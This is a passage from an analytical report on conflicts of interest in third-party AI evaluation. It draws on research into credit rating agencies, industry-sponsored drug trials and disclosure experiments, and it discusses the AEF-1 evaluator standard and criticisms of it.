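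Griffin and Tang came closer to testing the role of financial incentives in a separate study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011). They compared two departments of the same agency that had different incentives, one that issued new ratings and one that monitored them afterwards. The issuing department made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs, and the CDOs that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. If the issuing department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, the AAA slice of about a fifth of the CDOs would have failed a key test.

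Both departments belonged to the same agency, so an agency-wide lack of skill or data cannot explain why their assumptions differed. Griffin and Tang also ruled out changes in the CDOs' contents, long gaps in time between the two sets of assumptions, and the 2007 market collapse. An AI vendor could run a similar check by having staff who never deal with clients rescore the same conversations.

Some economists think the ratings were better than their reputation. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) concludes from the payments investors received that AAA mortgage securities "did ok". According to an NBER summary, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, total losses on mortgage securities without government backing were less than $350 billion by the end of 2013, or about 6.5% of their pre-crisis value. Many downgraded securities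 therefore kept paying investors most of what they were owed.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model partly by pointing out that, even in these markets, securities with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This shows that the ratings were informative, but they could still have been inflated. An agency could raise every rating by two notches without changing their order. Likewise, an AI evaluation vendor could rank chatbots correctly but set a pass mark low enough to let unsafe ones through.

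### When a third agency gained ground

Competition gives issuers more influence over the agencies they pay. Moody's and S&P dominated corporate ratings until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed across industries.

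Ratings rose in industries where Fitch gained more market share. In one of the main estimates, a 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one firm in five. This fell to about one in nine in an estimate that allowed for differences between individual firms. The effect was stronger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

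The ratings also became less useful for predicting defaults. Where Fitch had a 13% market share, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Becker and Milbourn found that financial accounts predicted defaults about equally well in industries with high and low Fitch shares, so Fitch does not seem to have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Fitch's share also did not follow growth in borrowing. Issuers could not have caused the rise in ratings by hiding low ones, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

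Other economists dispute the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another agency, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings improved when a second agency entered.

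A regulator cannot assume that more evaluation vendors will mean better ratings, because the outcome may depend on who chooses the vendor. Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign rating agencies to issuers aimed to remove the pressure agencies face when issuers choose them.

### Where reputation restrained agencies

Rating agencies have sometimes protected their reputations, as their defenders claim. Covitz and Harrison studied Moody's and S&P using data from 1997 to 2002 and, according to Becker and Milbourn, found strong evidence that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

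The finding is compatible with Becker and Milbourn's, because Fitch was still building its market share in those years. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best when competition is modest, since an agency that expects large future profits has more to lose from a bad rating. The finding also concerns the corporate market, where ratings have generally performed better than for complex products. Corporate borrowers publish accounts, so an agency can rate them without their help and outsiders can question the rating. The issuer of a complex security can avoid a rating by withholding information.

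Chatbots differ in the same way. A flattering rating is less likely to damage a vendor's reputation if outsiders cannot easily test the chatbot, as with Spring Health's Guide, than if it is open to the public.

Regulation may help too. The study of government bonds found that agencies were less inclined to inflate ratings to gain market share once regulators put more pressure on them.

### How far the comparison applies to emotional harm

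The strongest part of the Indian study, its comparison of ratings with later defaults, is the hardest to repeat for chatbots. Defaults are public, dated and fairly clear, and 706 of Baghai and Becker's 18,707 observations were followed by one within a year. Emotional harm leaves no comparable record, so a researcher who found that a vendor's clients scored higher could not easily tell whether the vendor was biased or its advice had worked.

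Defaults eventually expose mistakes in credit ratings, but this evidence is also imperfect. Agencies may first rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures, and defaults among the safest borrowers are so rare that the Indian sample contained none for AAA or AA firms.

Researchers could repeat the comparison between agencies more easily. They would need several vendors to rate the same chatbots and disclose which developers were their clients. They could then check whether each vendor scored its own clients higher than other vendors did. The tests use different scales, so the researchers would first have to make the scores comparable, such as by converting them to ranks.

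There are also far fewer chatbots than bonds. The Indian estimate used 562 observations of clients rated by more than one agency. With only ten such observations, and equally consistent ratings, the margin of error would be about seven times as wide. A bias would have to be about a full notch to be distinguishable from chance, so one the size found in India would go unnoticed. Finding no bias in a small comparison would therefore be only weak evidence that a vendor was impartial.

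The size of the bias might also differ. Credit analysts work with decades of default records, so they have less room to favour a client than an AI vendor does. But few laws yet depend on a chatbot's score, so a slightly higher score is probably worth less to a developer than a rating one notch higher is to a borrower near a regulatory threshold.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns vendors that rate their competitors. Credit agencies do not issue bonds that compete with the ones they rate, so none of these studies shows whether a therapy company would mark down a rival's chatbot. The nearest evidence is about ownership. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies in which these shareholders had important investments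 more favourably than S&P did. The difference was greater for larger and longer-held investments. This suggests that an owner's interests can raise a rating, but the study did not test whether an evaluator would lower a competitor's.

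## Evidence from clinical trials

Drug companies test their own products and often their rivals' too, so clinical trials provide some of the evidence about competitors that is missing from credit ratings. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds about 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. The company that pays for a trial usually also plans it, deciding which patients can enrol, whether the comparison group takes a placebo or a rival's drug, what doses both groups take, and which measurement is the primary outcome, the main test of whether the drug works.

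Researchers assign patients to groups at random. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who is taking which drug. These precautions prevent many biases, but they cannot correct an unfair choice of dose or make a company publish a disappointing result. Many trials take place after a drug is on the market, when companies want findings that their sales staff can show to doctors.

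### How often trials favour their sponsor

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour their funder's product. The main summary of research on it is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

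Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Bias explains only part of the gap in results. Companies may mostly test drugs that they have good reason to think will work, which would make favourable results more common even if every trial were fair. Oostrom found signs of both explanations in psychiatry, where companies funded trials of more effective drugs but also compared them with weaker ones.

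A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern in 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public full protocol (the detailed plan for a trial) and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

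Industry-sponsored studies do not always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite in animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. This may be because a company that is still deciding whether to develop a drug loses money if its early results are too optimistic. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 other studies.

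### When companies test their rivals' drugs

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) studied trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. They found 42 reports, 33 of them with company funding. They took the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's drug.

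Trials of the same two drugs contradicted one another, and most favoured the sponsor's drug. Bioethics Today reports that Eli Lilly's olanzapine beat Janssen's risperidone in all five trials that Lilly funded, while risperidone came out ahead in three of the four that Janssen funded. According to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*, Lilly's researchers presented a trial in 1996 that favoured olanzapine on some measures, and Janssen criticised its methods in a press statement the next day. Janssen then ran its own trial, and the first results, in 1998, gave risperidone an advantage.

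Testing only promising drugs cannot explain these contradictions, because two drugs cannot each be better than the other overall. Each might still be better for certain patients or on certain measures.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for choices that could have helped the sponsor. One obvious choice was the dose. By the mid-1990s, research suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. Several later trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses of risperidone than its manufacturer did. Some trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

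Companies can also gain from their choice of patients. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs reached the market, so some patients in the later trials might already have tried it without success. The researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such people.

Oostrom gives an example from research on depression. In 1996, researchers without a sponsor reviewed existing trials and concluded that St John's wort, a herbal supplement, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial and found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that many of Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not claim it worked for such patients. An evaluation vendor could similarly make a rival's chatbot look ineffective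 by testing it with users it was not designed for.

Heres and colleagues describe most of the possible biases they found as subtle and see no deliberate attempt to mislead readers. They acknowledge that only repeating each trial without the suspect feature could prove that the feature mattered. They also note that industry trials often had better methods than independent ones. The nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, so some were too small to show much. A regulator who ignored all sponsored trials would avoid their bias but lose much of the best evidence.

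One remedy proposed for drug trials would also work for AI ratings. A company testing its drug against a competitor's could ask the competitor to suggest the dose of the competing drug, since the manufacturer knows it best. An AI vendor could likewise ask a rival which version and settings of the rival's chatbot to test, and publish the answer.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom's study is the closest counterpart to the Indian research on credit ratings, because it compares trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, several trials compared Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

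The calculation is easiest to follow for paroxetine, another antidepressant. The table shows the average share of patients whose depression scores fell by at least half.

| Trials | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by paroxetine's maker | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not sponsored by its maker | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was 14 percentage points larger in the sponsored trials. Oostrom repeated this comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In simplified form, the model is:

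reported efficacy = b × sponsored + drug-in-pair effect + controls + error

Here, efficacy is how much better a drug did than the placebo or the weakest drug in the same trial. The variable sponsored is 1 if the drug's maker or marketer was involved in the trial and 0 otherwise. The drug-in-pair effect removes anything constant across trials that compare the same two drugs, including any real difference in how well they work. The controls are the publication year and the scale used to measure symptoms. The coefficient b is the extra efficacy associated with sponsorship.

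Oostrom estimated that sponsorship increased a drug's reported efficacy by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35 in the sample. Sponsorship also made a drug 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39%.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The estimate fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave more weight to trials with more patients, which suggests that large trials were less affected. The effect was clear for antidepressants but not statistically significant for antipsychotics, the drugs that Heres and colleagues had studied.

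Oostrom also found that the effect was 0.16 standard deviations when sponsored trials were compared with trials that had no industry sponsor, and 0.25 when the comparison was only between trials with different industry sponsors. The larger effect would make sense if each company made its own drug look better and its rival's look worse, as a therapy company might do when it ranks chatbots. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish that they differ, and they do not show how much of the effect came from making the rival's drug look worse.

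### Where the unfavourable trials went

Comparing published papers can show that sponsored drugs look better, but not which results went unreported. To find these, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, state its methods in advance and later submit the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, they took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article matching each trial.

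| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Published articles reported positive results in 48 of 51 antidepressant trials, or 94%. The FDA had judged only 51% of all registered trials, published or not, to be positive. The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but the benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

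In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the primary outcome the company specified beforehand, but the articles emphasized a different, positive result. Nine omitted the original outcome, and two gave it less prominence. Turner and colleagues could not tell how many of the missing trials the companies had withheld, because journal editors might have rejected some of them.

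The share of trials left unpublished also varied between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports from the same data that every fluoxetine (Prozac) trial was published in a journal, while 60% of sertraline trials and 67% of bupropion trials were not. Missing results can therefore change which drug seems best, as well as how effective they all seem.

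Missing trials seem to explain most of Oostrom's result too. Trials of sponsored drugs were more likely to be published if the drug had done well, but this link was weak for drugs without a sponsor. Of 163 registered antidepressant trials, only 23% had results in Oostrom's sample, so companies and academics may have run about four trials for each one readers can see. When Oostrom filled in the missing trials, the sponsorship effect fell by about 50% or 90%, depending on the method. Both figures require strong assumptions about results that outsiders have not seen.

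Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error allows for up to 45%. This seems to conflict with Heres and colleagues' concerns about dose, but Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs on the same standard outcome. The 0.17 therefore leaves out any advantage from choosing a weak competitor, highlighting a convenient outcome or writing a generous abstract. Those choices may explain why Heres and colleagues found such a strong pattern in abstracts about antipsychotics, while Oostrom found no clear effect in the underlying numbers.

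### Why checking the methods is not enough

Medical reviewers normally judge a trial with a checklist that covers whether the researchers assigned patients at random, hid the assignments, kept track of people who dropped out, and reported all the outcomes they had planned. If poor methods caused sponsorship bias, sponsored trials should do worse on these checks. Cochrane found no difference on any of them, and sponsored studies did better on blinding.

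The reviewers concluded that the standard checks do not measure the source of the bias. In a University of Sydney statement (2017), senior author Lisa Bero said that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate" such biases, and called for checklists that take funding into account.

The studies of individual drugs suggest where to look for bias. Each of the four main ways to favour a product takes different evidence to detect.

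| How a sponsor can gain | Example | What an outsider needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of competitor and dose | Trials that allowed 12 mg of risperidone | Someone who knows how the rival's drug works best |
| Choice of outcome | 11 antidepressant trials with a new main result | The original plan |
| Not publishing | 22 negative or questionable antidepressant trials | A list of every trial that began |
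| Favourable wording | Conclusions that go beyond the results | The full results |

Only the last is reliably visible in a published article. The standard checklist covers outcome reporting, but a reader who has only the article cannot easily tell that the main outcome has changed. Turner and colleagues found the 11 changes because they had the FDA's files.

A regulator who inspected only the method section of an AI rating would have the same problem. The section might correctly show that the raters did not know which chatbot they were scoring, that the AI judge agreed with clinicians, and that the vendor simulated hundreds of conversations, without showing that the vendor had run the test five times and kept the best result, or had tested a rival's old version. A vendor with a good research team could easily do better on the reported methods than a small university group, just as drug companies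 do. Good methods are still necessary, because a badly run test is unreliable whoever pays for it, but a regulator can learn little from them about whether a conflict of interest affected the result.

### Bias without payment

Psychotherapy researchers have a similar problem even when no company is involved. Researcher allegiance is a researcher's preference for a particular treatment, often one they developed or practise. In trials that compare two therapies, the one the researchers prefer tends to do better.

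Researchers' allegiance to a treatment can affect a trial even if nobody alters the data. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists suspected ways this happens, such as poor training of therapists, the investigator's enthusiasm for one treatment and a failure to publish disappointing results. Therapists always know which therapy they are giving, so these trials cannot be double-blind. If therapists giving the favoured treatment have an expert supervisor and the others have a short manual, the trial partly compares the quality of their training.

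Good results may also lead to allegiance, since a researcher might prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes how Munder and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations, using 79 comparisons from 48 studies of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Allegiance was more strongly linked to results in studies with weaker methods. If researchers just preferred the better therapy, study quality should not have mattered so much. The finding supports the idea that allegiance causes some of the bias, though weaker studies might differ in other ways.

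Checks on methods may help more with researchers' allegiance to a therapy than with the sponsorship of drug trials. Another remedy is to let supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* recommends such trials and describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, which awareness may reduce.

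Many people who write emotional-harm tests are therapists or psychologists, who may have an allegiance to their own methods. Those who work at a therapy company have both a professional and a financial reason to favour its product, so an outsider could not tell which had influenced a rating, though the error would be the same size either way.

### How much trial registration helped

Researchers register a trial by entering it in a public database and stating its primary outcome, ideally before the first patient enrols. Anyone can then see that the trial exists and whether the published article reports what the researchers planned. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. Proposals to set an AI test's scoring plan in advance are based on the same idea.

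Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards. Registered trials showed almost no effect, compared with 0.19 for the others, but this comparison is less certain because only 12% of the sample had ever been registered. During the same period, a 2007 US law required companies to report the results of many trials, and people became less tolerant of hidden results. Oostrom concludes that registration may be effective but that its influence is hard to separate from that of these other changes.

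*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials, funded by a US government institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

Researchers had registered every trial in the later group before publication, but none in the earlier group. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on a measure of heart health other than the main one. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main one, and the share of successful trials might have stayed close to its old level. Unpublished trials are unlikely to explain the drop, because nearly all trials of this size are published.

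But other things changed around the time registration began, so the data cannot isolate its effect. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become much more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

Their study is also weak evidence about conflicts of interest. The government was the main funder throughout, and industry involvement was not associated with whether a trial succeeded. If registration caused the decline, it did so by stopping researchers from choosing an outcome after the trial, which academics without a sponsor can also be tempted to do.

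*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) updated the FDA comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants to test whether reporting had improved. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals also accurately reported 7 of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much as the older drugs'.

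For two of the four drugs, companies published every trial accurately. Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, and all five were negative. The update's researchers think that registration and the reporting law played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

All three studies are consistent with a real benefit from registration, but none can prove it. They agree more on its limits. Oostrom estimates that only a quarter of registered trials report their results. Many journals still publish trials that registered late or never, and by the 2022 update the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for missing results. A register of AI tests would need someone to check it and penalise vendors who ignored it.

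### What drug regulators can see

The FDA sees the plan before a trial begins and the raw data afterwards. Its own statisticians repeat the analysis, and it can refuse to let the company sell the drug. Its access to the plans and data meant it knew that about half of the antidepressant trials had failed, while doctors were reading that nearly all had succeeded. The companies had the same conflict of interest when reporting to the FDA as when reporting to doctors, but the FDA had the information and authority to correct for it.

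Few readers of AI ratings have anything close to a drug regulator's access to test results. A parent or employer who sees a chatbot's score, or a regulator that receives only a finished report, is like a doctor who sees only the published trials. Drug regulation shows that companies can safely test their own products when a public body sees every result and can reject the product, so it is poor support for the claim that they can do so without that oversight.

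Some bias might affect even the FDA's decisions. Oostrom calculates that without the sponsorship effect, 70% of the drugs in the sample would have won approval instead of 77%. This assumes that the exaggeration reaches the FDA, which is doubtful if most of it comes from not publishing trials that the FDA has already seen. The FDA's position is also weaker once a drug is on sale. Turner and colleagues' comparisons cover only trials from before approval, and nobody had yet checked later trials in the same way.

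Nearly all of these studies measure whether a drug works, but an emotional-harm rating is about safety, where the evidence is thinnest. Cochrane found only four papers on how sponsorship affected reports of harm, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. Companies have at least as much reason to play down harm as to exaggerate benefit, but these studies don't show how often they play down harm.

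A drug is the same molecule in every trial, but developers change their chatbots often, so two vendors who disagree about a chatbot may have tested different versions. Any comparison between vendors would have to use the same version.

The comparison with clinical trials is inexact because AI evaluations cost much less, which makes them easier to repeat but also makes unfavourable results easier to hide. Few people can afford to repeat a $35 million trial, whereas rerunning VERA-MH on a public chatbot is cheap. However, a drug trial involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, and it leaves records in hospitals even if the company never publishes it. A vendor can privately test its own chatbot twenty times in a week and register only the twenty-first test without breaking the register's rules.

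## Disclosure and internal walls

A public register can reveal that a vendor hid a test, but it doesn't remove the vendor's reasons for hiding it. Most conflict-of-interest policies don't remove those reasons either. They let people keep the tie that creates the conflict but require them to declare it or stay out of decisions it might affect. Coefficient Giving, the AI safety grantmaker, has a graded policy of this kind for its staff. Depending on how serious the conflict is and whether another suitable reviewer is available, someone investigating a possible grant may have to tell the grant's approvers about the conflict, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw.

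The main practical argument for managing conflicts is that suitable reviewers are often scarce. Few people understand both suicide care and language models, and many who do have worked for a therapy company or an AI developer. A ban on all ties could leave the testing to people who know less. A vendor can also disclose its clients in an afternoon, while selling a consulting business might take years. Readers who know about a tie can, in principle, discount the rating. According to MIT's policy on conflicts in research, proper management "depends on full and prompt disclosure".

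Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine the people who oversee them, sets out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market price, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. Apollo still depends on fees from the companies it evaluates, but these rules remove some of the more direct ways to reward a good result.

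### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common rules with AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) reports early adoption of the standard, with links to work by METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard, so at least one evaluator helped write the rules that readers are meant to judge it by.

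AEF-1 is strictest about control, requiring that the rated company "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For most other ties, it requires only that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist of these conflicts includes whether any of the evaluators also work for the rated company or a direct competitor at the time. Another provision covers equity, including any stake that a competitor of the rated company holds in the evaluator. On payment, the Forum's open letter of September 2026 rules out any reward that depends on the findings.

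The control clause would exclude Spring Health's rating of its own AI, because the company controls the people who produced the score. Its ratings of ChatGPT and Claude would pass the clause, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls Spring Health. The researchers would still have to disclose that they work for a company that arguably competes with both. AEF-1 would therefore require disclosure of the conflict that matters most for emotional-harm ratings, but would not clearly prevent it.

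### Gaps in the standard

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two criticisms of the Forum in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, while staff move freely between all three. People involved in the Forum's work replied by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026) examines the standard and finds that it allows several important conflicts.

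The checklist covers only work that staff do for the rated company or its competitors during the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's report for the job talks, so METR seems to have revealed more than the question required. The fault lay in the checklist, since another evaluator could complete it correctly without disclosing such talks.

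Disclosure questions can also miss evaluators' past work for the company they evaluate. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. In another case, Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

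Talks about a future job are a more serious conflict than past consulting, because a future employer can still reward a generous evaluation. Past consulting might make an evaluator sympathetic to a former client, but it might equally have shown them where the client's product is weak. Readers can take that history into account only if the evaluator discloses it.

Journals set a look-back period for disclosing interests. Bak-Coleman cites the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The form used by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the previous 36 months and includes grants, consulting fees, speaking fees, travel, patents, unpaid leadership roles and shares. It also covers ties to any organisation whose interests the article might affect, which would include a competitor. The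 form depends on authors' honesty, but anyone can check part of it against a public database where US drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors. There is no equivalent database for AI evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a look-back period by proposing mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. A cooling-off rule would have kept Cunningham off any evaluation of OpenAI for a time, whereas a look-back rule would only have required disclosing the earlier job to readers. The cooling-off rule would also reduce the already small supply of qualified evaluators.

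Without imposing a waiting period, a rule could require an evaluator who starts discussing a job with the rated company to tell a supervisor the same day and leave the evaluation. The evaluator would lose one assignment, and the team would lose one person.

The second gap is that AEF-1 bars control by the rated company but does not expressly bar control by its rivals. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could each control an evaluator that assesses the other without breaking the clause. The nearest real case is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four assessors in November 2026.

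Bak-Coleman does not allege that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements do not settle whether it does. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Goodfire has less incentive to favor Anthropic than it would if it owned Anthropic shares, because it does not gain directly when Anthropic's sales rise. It might still be harsh on OpenAI in a report to please Anthropic, which could invest more later, or be kind to OpenAI to win another assignment. Which incentive is stronger depends on the size of the stake and the value of the assignment.

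The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology limit who votes on their treatment guidelines. A panel member connected to a company whose product competes with one the guideline covers may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluator could similarly let a competitor's clinicians comment on a scoring guide while others decide what it contains. Spring Health could contribute its knowledge of suicide care on those terms.

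Bak-Coleman also criticises how the standard treats personal ties. In an invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation that then assesses the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal the sister's shares. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a broader duty for evaluators to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditing firms must.

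### Dependence on the next invitation

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does nothing about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Disclosure is a poor remedy because almost all evaluators need developers' cooperation and could make the same disclosure, so readers still couldn't tell which ones had softened their findings.

Anthropic holds that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. But METR, one of its evaluators, uses significant amounts of free model access from developers in its evaluations and research. Short contracts are also a concern, because an evaluator on one will be thinking about renewal while it writes its findings. The OpenAI assessments announced in November are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded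 Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that developers grant access for several years and give participants written terms that cover its length and renewal. A developer could not then quietly withdraw access after one bad report. It would regain leverage towards the end of the term, unless the contract also specified valid reasons not to renew. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators, which reduces bias from familiarity. An evaluator that knows its turn will end whatever it finds has less to gain from a lenient report, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

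Evaluators can also negotiate the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research is allowed to explain publicly the conditions of its assessment at OpenAI. METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had removed information from its report and whether the findings depended on that information. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A developer can still punish a critic, but these rights make it harder to do so in secret.

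Evaluators need less permission to test for emotional harm, because anyone can talk to a public chatbot. But they still need permission to get records of real conversations or to use a restricted product such as Spring Health's Guide.

### Whether readers can use a disclosure

Disclosure protects readers only if they adjust for the conflict by about the right amount, and if the person who discloses it does not become more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and guessed how much money they held, after getting advice from other students who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers told some guessers about the incentive to push guesses up.

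| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew about the incentive, compared with about $3 when they did not. But the advice rose by $4, so their guesses were higher than without disclosure. Advisers earned more and guessers earned less than when the conflict was secret.

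The researchers suggest that advisers may have slanted their advice more because they expected the guessers to discount it, and may also have felt entitled to mislead someone who had been warned. Both reasons could apply to an evaluation vendor that discloses its clients and then feels free to score them generously. However, the advisers were students who had no reputation to protect and would not meet the same guessers again. A vendor that publishes its scoring guide and transcripts has more reason to be careful.

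Later experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but were more likely to follow the advice. Rejecting it seemed to feel like accusing the adviser of bias or denying them a bonus. This pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. An employer reading a rating alone is therefore under less pressure than one who hears about the conflict from a salesperson in person.

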